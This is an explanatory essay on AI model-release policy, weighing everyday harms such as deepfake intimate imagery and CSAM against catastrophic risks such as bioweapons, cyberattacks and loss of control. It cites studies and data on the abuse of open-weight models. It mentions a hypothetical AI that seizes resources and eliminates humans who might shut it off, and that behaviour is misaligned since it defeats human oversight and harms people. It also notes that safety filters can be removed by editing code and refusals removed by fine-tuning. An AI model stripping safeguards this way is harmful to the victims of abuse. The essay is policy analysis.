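# Whether one AI model-release policy can address both everyday harms and catastrophic risks

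## What a release decision controls

A release policy is the set of rules an AI developer or government uses to decide who gets access to a model, in what form and on what conditions. Suppose a developer has trained an image model that turns written descriptions into photorealistic pictures, and a text model that can write working software and answer specialist questions in biology. It can restrict each model to its own staff, invite a few outside testers, offer it to the public through a website, or post its files online for anyone to download. The developer must also set conditions, such as whether users must identify themselves, which requests the system refuses and what the licence forbids.

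People are likely to misuse the image generator to cause everyday harms, which already occur often and fall on identifiable people ("everyday" refers to frequency, not severity). Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent, and AI tools can now produce it from an ordinary photograph. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. It is illegal to make or hold in most countries, and offenders now produce some of it with AI tools.

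The worry with the text model is more about catastrophic risk, which includes help with biological or chemical weapons, or with cyberattacks, that could kill many people or cause national or global damage. It usually also includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

Whether one policy can deal with both models depends partly on what a release decision can control at all.

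### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, based on systems publicised over five years. Public argument often treats release as a choice between open and closed.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See published samples, at most | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
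| Gradual or staged | Use part of the system, then more of it | Delay or cancel the next step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests and receive outputs | Filter, log, ban users, change the model | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Build software on the model, sometimes train it further | The same, with limits on each account's use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Set licence terms, publish warnings | Meta's OPT-175B |
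| Fully open | The same, with training data and code as well | The same | BigScience's BLOOM |

A website and an API are both forms of hosted access, because the model stays on servers the developer controls. With both downloadable and fully open systems, the developer releases the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. People often call such models open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many developers withhold the training data or code, so "open-weight" is usually the accurate term.

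Staged release means moving through the other levels in this list over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted use before the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, which ended the staged release early.

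A developer can also gate a model, giving access only to people it selects. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Solaiman noted that gating works less well for downloadable models, because a person with legitimate access can pass the files on.

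The Chinese developer Z.ai moved from gated access to open weights in two weeks in August 2026. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of its text model GLM-5.3, which had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai released the weights on the download site Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a practical example of staged release. However, Z.ai co-wrote that framework, and Anthropic, a competitor, judged that the released model lacked meaningful safeguards. Two weeks is also less time than Solaiman estimated for substantial research on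 a system's social effects, which was at least several weeks and sometimes years.

Releasing a model does not determine how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, and divides access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for a given purpose. Running Meta's open-weight text model Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialist chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, but a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. A simple interface also widens access by letting people with no technical skill use a model they could not have set up themselves. If the developer in the example published both sets of weights on the same day, far more people might run the image generator on their own machines.

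### Hosted access and open weights

OpenAI's DALL·E 2, an image generator from April 2022, shows how many controls a host can apply. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the ones OpenAI reported. The company removed sexual content from the training data, blocked requests containing explicit terms or celebrities' names, and checked the finished images. Users had to register, and OpenAI could suspend them. It also kept updating the system as problems came up.

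That last power matters when a fault appears after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not withdraw the copies already on other people's machines.

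A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of the other controls a host has. A filter that checks requests or outputs is a separate program, and anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with such a filter, but users could disable it by editing the code that ran the model. The developer has no logs to search for abuse and no accounts to close. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep using the old one.

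After an open-weight release, the remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights beforehand and the documents that accompany them. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, but the *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as still immature. The documents are model cards (which describe a model), acceptable-use policies and licences, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes strengthening all three. Licences are hard to enforce when the developer cannot see who is using the model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use despite an explicit ban in the licence.

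Hosting a model lets its developer intervene against misuse, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Around the end of 2025, users of xAI's hosted model Grok used its image-editing feature to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The feature produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Kamachee and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that closed models can face severe misuse too.

There are also good reasons to give up control. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internals, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and make everyone less dependent on a few companies. They can also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a security breach after the guardrails on leading US models hindered its work. However, a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back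 once they are public.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Open weights also let other people change the model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, that changes what a finished model can or will do. A clinic might fine-tune a text model on medical notes, and a speaker of a small language might teach a model that language. The same process can remove a model's refusals or enable an image generator to produce sexual content. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training unintentionally.

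Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so people often train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves such a grid, W, unchanged and learns two much thinner grids, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter contains only 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The adapter is useless without its original model, but it takes little computing power to train and is easy to share.

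Fine-tuning let people misuse image generators to depict private individuals. DreamBooth, a technique that appeared in September 2022, could teach a model what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues write that before then, people misusing Stable Diffusion had mostly made images of celebrities, whom the model could already depict. Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters there in 2024. An adapter can encode a drawing style as easily as a face, so that number shows how common fine-tuning is but is only weak evidence of abuse.

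Large text models have attracted far less of this activity, at least in public. The *GLM-5.3* download page on Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed copies and only three fine-tuned versions. Hardware is probably part of the reason, since the model has 753 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues likewise expect mainly well-resourced groups to modify the largest models, but they note that if one capable team removes the safeguards and posts the result, everyone else can download it without repeating the work.

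Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API without releasing its weights. Solaiman and colleagues note that this too can override the model's guardrails, but the host can at least inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

### Down the supply chain

Several parties usually handle an open-weight model before it harms anyone. Kamachee and colleagues trace this sequence for intimate deepfakes, starting with a developer such as Stability AI or Alibaba. The developer chooses the training data and decides whether and when to publish the weights. It can also test what the model does after hostile fine-tuning, which is closer to the real threat than testing the model as released.

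The files then go to a distribution platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which hosts models for download. The platform cannot alter the copies people already have, but it can refuse or remove models made for abuse. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. In response, deepfake makers archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

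Modifiers download a model, fine-tune it and often upload the result, so a model can be modified many times. Because modifiers are numerous and may live anywhere, platform rules and criminal law are the main ways to restrain them. Casper and colleagues observe that long chains of modification, which often cross national borders, also make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

Some of the modified models end up inside apps. With a "nudify" app, a user only has to upload a photograph. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew over 24 million unique visitors, according to figures from the research firm Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite. An app's operator could screen uploads, but one who built the app for abuse has no wish to. Web hosts and payment companies can still withdraw their services. The images spread on content platforms such as X and 4chan, which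 can delete them and ban accounts, but only after the images have been made.

A person with some technical skill can skip the app and make the images at home. Someone planning an attack could also run a text model at home, and would not need to post anything on a content platform. The later opportunities to intervene in that case are mostly outside the AI industry. For example, companies that synthesise DNA to order can check what their customers request.

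### Three meanings of "one policy"

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, already covers deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks together, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. A single policy for these dangers would go further than a single report, and it could mean any of three things.

A single policy could mean one decision procedure. For each of the two models, the developer would ask who might misuse it, test it, estimate what its release would add to the tools people already have, and only then choose a form of access. The same steps could lead to open weights for one model and hosted access for the other. Tse and colleagues' framework works roughly like this, sorting models into those fit for full release, those that need a restricted or staged release, and those that the developer should hold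 back. Its "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, concern cyberattack, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, with no separate one for sexual imagery.

A single threshold for restricting access would be more demanding than a single procedure. The developer would need a common scale for comparing many near-certain injuries to individuals with a small chance of an enormous disaster, and a point on that scale beyond which it would not publish weights. A developer that doubts such a scale exists can set a separate threshold for each hazard and still follow one procedure.

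One policy could also mean using the same safeguards for both models. Some measures carry over easily. Closing an abusive account, for example, cuts off a person making nude images of a colleague as well as a person asking for help with a virus. But a block on celebrities' names, like the one OpenAI put on DALL·E 2, would not stop anyone from getting help with a virus.

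## How everyday harms and catastrophic risks differ

Whether one threshold can cover both a fake nude image of a schoolteacher and a small chance of a pandemic depends on whether they differ in kind or only in degree.

### What the two terms cover

Everyday harms are frequent and fall on identifiable people. A catastrophic risk is the possibility that one event, or a chain of events, kills many people or does damage on a national or global scale. The terms are not quite parallel, because a risk, unlike a harm, is only a possibility. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, an everyday harm such as next year's image abuse is also a risk, with a probability close to 100%. A fair comparison therefore weighs the image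 abuse people expect next year against the chance of a catastrophe in the same year.

Neither definition contains a number, and "many people" is open to interpretation. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who reserved the word "catastrophe" for improbable events whose harm is "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before them. His definition excludes disasters that people saw coming and those that built up slowly. Existential risk is a narrower category, covering only human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. An attack that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

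The word "everyday" seems to describe frequency rather than severity. Road deaths happen every day, and nobody thinks they are trivial. But the word can suggest a minor nuisance, and a student whose classmates have shared fake nude images of her may well object to it. There is some history behind that objection. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google to speak about existential risk, distinguished his concerns from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Labels can influence which problems get staff and money, so it's worth stating severity separately.

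### Testing the marks of difference

Kasirzadeh reports that writers usually separate existential from social risks by their scope and severity. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) instead lists non-consensual intimate imagery, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons together as ways to misuse open-weight models, and proposes one framework for assessing all of them.

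Severity alone does not clearly separate everyday harms from catastrophic risks, because it combines how badly each victim suffers with how many victims one event has. A CSAM case may involve only one victim, yet the abuse of that child can be among the worst things that happen to anyone. Catastrophes are distinguished by their number of victims, which depends on what counts as one event. If a fraud ring uses a text model to take $50 from each of two million people, their banks see two million small thefts, while a prosecutor may see one $100 million crime. The same problem arises when an offender uses one fine-tuned model to make CSAM of hundreds of children. Producing CSAM at scale doesn't make it a catastrophic risk as defined here, but the total suffering could still exceed that of a disaster that makes headlines.

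Frequency is a matter of degree, and it can change. Hospitals, for example, once had no reason to expect ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Frequency is a poor guide to how bad a harm is, but it greatly affects how well anyone can estimate it, because frequent events supply data. Researchers can count last year's cases of image abuse, however imperfectly, and use them to predict this year's, but they can't do the same for AI-assisted pandemics.

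Annual losses are more predictable when they come independently than when they come all at once. Suppose each of 100 million people has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a victim in a given year. The expected number of victims is 100,000, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is only about 316, so the total varies little from year to year. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that one event kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year, but on average 999 years in every 1,000 have none and the other has 10 million.

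Everyday harms are not fully independent either. When Grok's image-editing feature began producing sexualised images, it exposed a great many people to harm in the same few weeks. These harms shared a cause, but the harm to one victim did not generally make the harm to another worse. In cyberattacks on hospitals, each shutdown can make the others more harmful. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere if attackers shut down one hospital, but patients have nowhere to go if every hospital in a region is shut down at once. Deaths may then rise much faster than the number of hospitals shut down. The attackers might use the same model and software flaw in both cases.

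Of all the marks, this comes closest to a difference in kind, though attackers can move gradually from one side to the other. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this is easier when many organisations rely on the same system, because a single flaw then affects them all. Their example is Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created security risks across much of the world's computing because so many machines used Intel or ARM-based processors. They count the danger of such shared dependence as a point in favour of open weights, because people can customise open models more and the resulting systems may not all fail together.

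Typical everyday harms and catastrophic risks also differ in the number and skill of their perpetrators. Many people with little skill can commit image abuse with a nudify app, while a biological attack would probably need a few highly skilled people. Mass fraud fits neither pattern, because a small group can reach millions of victims. AI may also narrow the skill gap, which is much of the reason for worrying about biological attacks. And if an AI system escaped human control, there might be no human perpetrator at all. The distinction is still useful for policy, because a control that stops the least skilled 90% of users might prevent a lot of image abuse but do little about an attack that only the most skilled 1% could attempt.

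Finally, whether a harm has identifiable victims who can complain and sue depends mostly on whether it has happened yet, rather than on whether it is everyday or catastrophic. People who already appear in NCII can come forward, but before a model is released, nobody can name the people who will appear in fake nude images made with it, just as nobody can name the victims of a future pandemic until it happens. Even after some everyday harms occur, there may be no victim who can come forward and sue. Fraud victims may never find out who robbed them or report it, and some AI-generated CSAM depicts no actual child, even if the model learned from images of real abuse.

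### Harms that add up

Everyday harms can add up to a large total, as when 100,000 people each suffer separately. They can also interact, so that each harm makes later ones more likely or more damaging. Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk concerns harms that interact.

Under the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It seizes resources and eliminates humans because they might switch it off. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes and propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, automation has eliminated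 nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, countries are too distrustful and too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that shocks can spread globally, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, as the hypothesis requires. The second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulations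 to find early warning signs. That seems a reasonable research agenda, but in proposing it she concedes that the tools don't exist yet. Her scenario describes a possible path without estimating how likely it is.

It also gives only limited support to treating any particular everyday harm as a step towards catastrophe. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and the deepfakes in her scenario do damage by corrupting political debate. NCII might contribute by making people distrust images in general, but the harm to its victims is a much stronger reason to control it.

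The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares decisive risk to nuclear war and accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Before a financial crisis, banks may run down their cash reserves for decades. As long as they can borrow from one another, one bank's shortfall causes no alarm, so there may be no small accident that prompts regulators to act. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that how quickly a disaster unfolds is a separate question from how severe it is. A sudden nuclear escalation could leave survivors with barely enough to live on, and AI systems could gain power slowly before destroying humanity.

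Their exchange also shows a problem with judging releases one at a time. The precautionary principle, in Vredenburgh's rough version, rules out policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a government sets the limit at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and each new model adds 0.001 percentage points. A hundred releases would reach the limit, though none would come near it alone. Vredenburgh adds that the limit is probably vague, so one more release will never seem to make the difference. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the accumulated risk must cross the limit at some point, though they accept that the point may be hard to identify in practice. They also say decision-makers should count how each year of development makes further development more likely. This answer works in principle, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do about the model it has just finished,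 especially when competitors are adding to the same total.

### Ranking by expected harm

One way to compare different dangers is to multiply how bad each would be by how likely it is. As an invented example, suppose image abuse harms 100,000 people a year and each case counts as one unit of harm, for a total of 100,000 units a year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack would kill 10 million people and each death counts as 100 units. The attack would do a billion units of harm, so its expected harm per year is a billion units multiplied by the chance of it happening that year.

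If that chance is 0.1%, the attack weighs 1,000,000 units, ten times as much as the image abuse. If it is 0.001%, the attack weighs 10,000 units, a tenth as much. The two weigh the same at 0.01%, or one in 10,000 a year.

Ten years without an attack would barely help show which figure is right, because the probability of such a decade is about 99% if the yearly chance is 0.1% and about 99.99% if it is 0.001%. Researchers can look for indirect evidence, such as how much a model helps people with the steps of an attack, but turning that into a yearly probability takes a lot of guesswork.

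The ranking also depends on how many units of harm a death counts for compared with a case of image abuse, which is a value judgement. The table compares the attack's expected harm under different assumptions with the 100,000 units for image abuse.

| Yearly chance of attack | 10 units per death | 100 units per death | 1,000 units per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
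| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is more hopeful about estimating such chances. *AI Snake Oil* argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too uncertain to justify restricting people's freedom. In response, Tokson breaks extinction into three parts: people build an AI more capable than humans, its goals turn out to conflict with theirs, and humanity dies out as other displaced species have. Each part has precedents, so a forecaster can estimate each and multiply the results. This is better than guessing the overall probability directly, but it also multiplies the errors. If a forecaster can only place each part between 4% and 20%, the product could range from 0.0064% to 0.8%, a 125-fold difference.

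In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases like this, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. He suggests break-even analysis, which means checking whether the decision comes out the same across the whole range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing the probabilities. In the invented example, the range from 0.001% to 0.1% includes the break-even point of 0.01%, so the method gives no ranking. It does show that evidence putting the yearly chance clearly above or below that point would help.

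A developer may still have reason to address the danger that ranks second. If a control is easy to implement and would prevent a lot of image abuse, it may be worth adopting whatever the chance of a biological attack. A release decision should depend on how much each option would change each kind of harm, which can't be read from a ranking of the totals.

### Extra weight for the worst case

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Comparing expected harms already follows this rule. If the attack in the example killed a billion people instead of 10 million, the break-even chance would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%. Giving the worst case *extra* weight means counting it for more than its probability times its severity.

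Weitzman's work on climate change is the best-known mathematical argument for taking extreme outcomes more seriously. It concerns "fat tails", probability distributions in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. As a simplified example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1%, which makes 100 expected deaths. If an attack ten times as deadly is a hundred times less likely, it adds only 10 expected deaths, and an analyst can safely leave out even larger attacks. But if each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack only five times less likely, successive sizes add 100, 200, 400 and 800 expected deaths. The total then depends mainly on the largest attack the analyst considers.

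Weitzman argues that limited knowledge makes the tails of a probability distribution fatter. Someone estimating the spread of possible outcomes from little data must allow for the true spread being larger than it looks, which makes extreme outcomes more probable. Under his "dismal theorem", if tails are fat in this way and people are risk-averse, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite unless the analyst limits how bad things can get. Weitzman sets that limit using a figure like the value economists place on a statistical life, but for the loss of civilisation or the natural world. The results depend heavily on this figure, which nobody knows how to choose.

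This supports examining the most extreme outcomes closely, rather than treating 10 million deaths as the only possible catastrophe. It gives much weaker support for adding a fixed bonus for catastrophic AI risk. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts Weitzman's point about choosing distributions carefully, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman wanted people to decide case by case whether the theorem applies, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technical details.

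Weitzman's test for a particular case is how much people already know about it. He worried less about large asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. By that test, AI-assisted biological attacks look more like climate change than like asteroids because people have so little experience of them, while there is plenty of data on image abuse. Weitzman did include "runaway computer systems" in a short list of nightmare scenarios. He felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but he was writing in 2009 and called this judgment little more than raw intuition.

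Writing about law and policy, Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for precautions against worst cases in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers are so uncertain that nobody can assign them probabilities. The first two are reasons to take expected harm seriously, and only the third might justify giving catastrophic losses extra weight.

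When probabilities are unavailable, one option is to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, B looks sensible. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face an unacceptable outcome. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

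Tokson thinks AI is a prime case for maximin. For release decisions, the hardest condition to meet is probably that the gains given up matter little, because the researchers and hospitals that rely on open weights would care about losing them. Maximin becomes more attractive if hosted access would serve most users nearly as well. So the rule might favour withholding the weights of one model and releasing those of another, even if the worst case is the same for both.

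Sunstein also warns that a society following maximin may spend everything on many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and have nothing left for those that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, even if some are 90% likely. This concern applies directly to everyday harms. In the invented example, maximin would put the attack ahead of image abuse whether the attack's yearly chance was 0.1% or one in a trillion, unless someone first dismissed the smaller chance as unrealistic.

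He doesn't reject maximin altogether, and thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also cites experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and suggests that precautions could plausibly work similarly. A release policy based on this approach would prohibit any release that raised the chance of catastrophe above a fixed limit, and weigh everything else, including image abuse, by expected harm. Someone would still have to estimate whether a given release crosses the limit.

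## What the evidence for each kind of harm consists of

Researchers study image abuse mainly through the traces that perpetrators and victims leave. They have no cases of AI-assisted biological attacks to count, so they test models, run experiments with volunteers and ask experts what might happen.

### Deepfake models and the images people make with them

Most studies of intimate deepfakes count what perpetrators leave in public. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models on Civitai, a site where people can tag the files they upload. The tag "Celebrity" nearly always marks a model that produces photorealistic images of a particular person. By the end of 2024 the site had 34,439 models with this tag, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. About 80% of these models were LoRA adapters. The researchers also examined 15,349 variants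 of two families of open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these variants depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

These are counts of tools, so they are weak evidence of how many images exist. One download may lead to a thousand images or to none. The tag also covers any likeness, sexual or not. Only 77 of the models had the tag "nude" and 46 had "nsfw", though 4,998 had "sexy". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave explicit tags off, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many did. So we can't tell from the tags how many of the models were for sexual imagery. The study also excludes any model that people shared privately.

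The upload dates are more useful for release policy. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December, 44.3% of the month's new Flux adapters on Civitai targeted identifiable people. Only the timing links this change in behaviour to the release, and Civitai's growing popularity could explain part of the change.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined the abuse more directly by studying a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photographs of people and ask others to make sexual images of them. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected 49,874 media files. Automated classifiers labeled 15,902 images as nonconsensual AI-generated sexual content, and adding 8,203 videos brought the total to 24,105 items. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of all items and 60.3% of the videos.

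The researchers then used a commercial detector, Hive AI, to guess which model had produced each item. For each video, they ran it on five random frames and took the most common result. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video generator from Alibaba, including 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of the videos of other people. Wan can animate a single photograph, so a perpetrator doesn't need an adapter trained on the target's face. Among fully synthetic images, the detector attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family.

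The research that Cui and colleagues cite to support the detector is about telling AI images from real ones, not identifying which model made them, so it doesn't show how reliable these attributions are. But Kamachee and colleagues, using another method, also found Wan in the lead. Among ten open-weight families of video models, Wan accounted for 62% of search results for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of results for other models. It also accounted for 94% of explicit videos on Civitai and 91% of the rest, so much of its share of abuse probably reflects its general popularity. These searches covered explicit content in general, which the researchers used as a proxy for NCII.

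Cui and colleagues also describe a shift away from celebrities, who made up 95.3% of targets in earlier studies. Part of that shift may come from where researchers looked, since an important earlier source, the site MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrity targets. Users of the 4chan board can request any target, so it probably gives a better picture of whom users want to target. But a single 41-day sample can't show a trend, and the classifier that separated celebrities from other people correctly labeled only 88 of 100 test images.

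A third kind of evidence comes from testing the tools. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Researchers asked the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, without trick wording, to make a woman topless, and seven complied. Only 3% of the tools they audited had any moderation. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this. The test didn't measure how many people use the tools this way, but it identified specific tools that Hugging Face could fix or remove.

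### Asking the victims

Surveys can reach people whose images never appear on a public forum. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of those surveyed, 2.2% reported being victims and 1.8% reported being perpetrators. In a country of 50 million adults, 2.2% would be 1.1 million people.

When so few people say yes, small errors matter. If 1% of respondents carelessly ticked the wrong box, they would account for nearly half of the reported victims. Surveys also miss the many victims who never find out. Cui and colleagues found that images of people who weren't celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

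Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys of teenagers with much higher figures. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. In the United Kingdom, 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure measures the share of teenagers who were victims. A single case in a school of 1,000 students could lead all of them to answer yes to the American question, and "experienced" may include seeing a deepfake of someone else.

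Surveys are also of little use for tracing harm to a model release, because even a victim who knows who made an image will rarely know which model that person used.

### How fast abuse imagery is growing

The most alarming numbers about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are growth rates. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, has published three very different rates for the same year. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported a 26,362% rise in AI videos. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put the rise in images and videos together at 14%. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gave a 154% rise in reports, each of which can cover many images.

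| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | 26,362% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | 14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | 154% |

The percentage increase for videos is so large because analysts found only 13 in 2024. If they had found 130, a rise to 3,440 would have been about 2,500%. An increase of more than 3,400 videos is still serious, especially as the IWF put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. But the table implies that the number of images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Some offenders may have switched from images to video, or analysts may have found a different sample.

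Counts of still images have since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. All of these figures count what analysts found and recognised as AI-generated, which depends partly on where they looked. Recognition is also getting harder, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes the line between AI-generated and other abuse imagery as blurring.

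Children's own reports to Report Remove, a British service that helps them remove sexual images of themselves, provide evidence that doesn't depend on analysts' searches. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service, but the IWF's count also shows an increase.

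The American figures show how badly a count can mislead. Companies and the public report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

These reports cover far more than AI-generated images. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for new AI images, written requests, and old photographs found in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 such reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-made abuse material, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Amazon later told Bloomberg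 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned images from the public web before training its models on them, and reported anything that seemed to match known CSAM.

Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports from these scans in 2025. After human review, it concluded that 99.6% were false positives and retracted all but 4,376.

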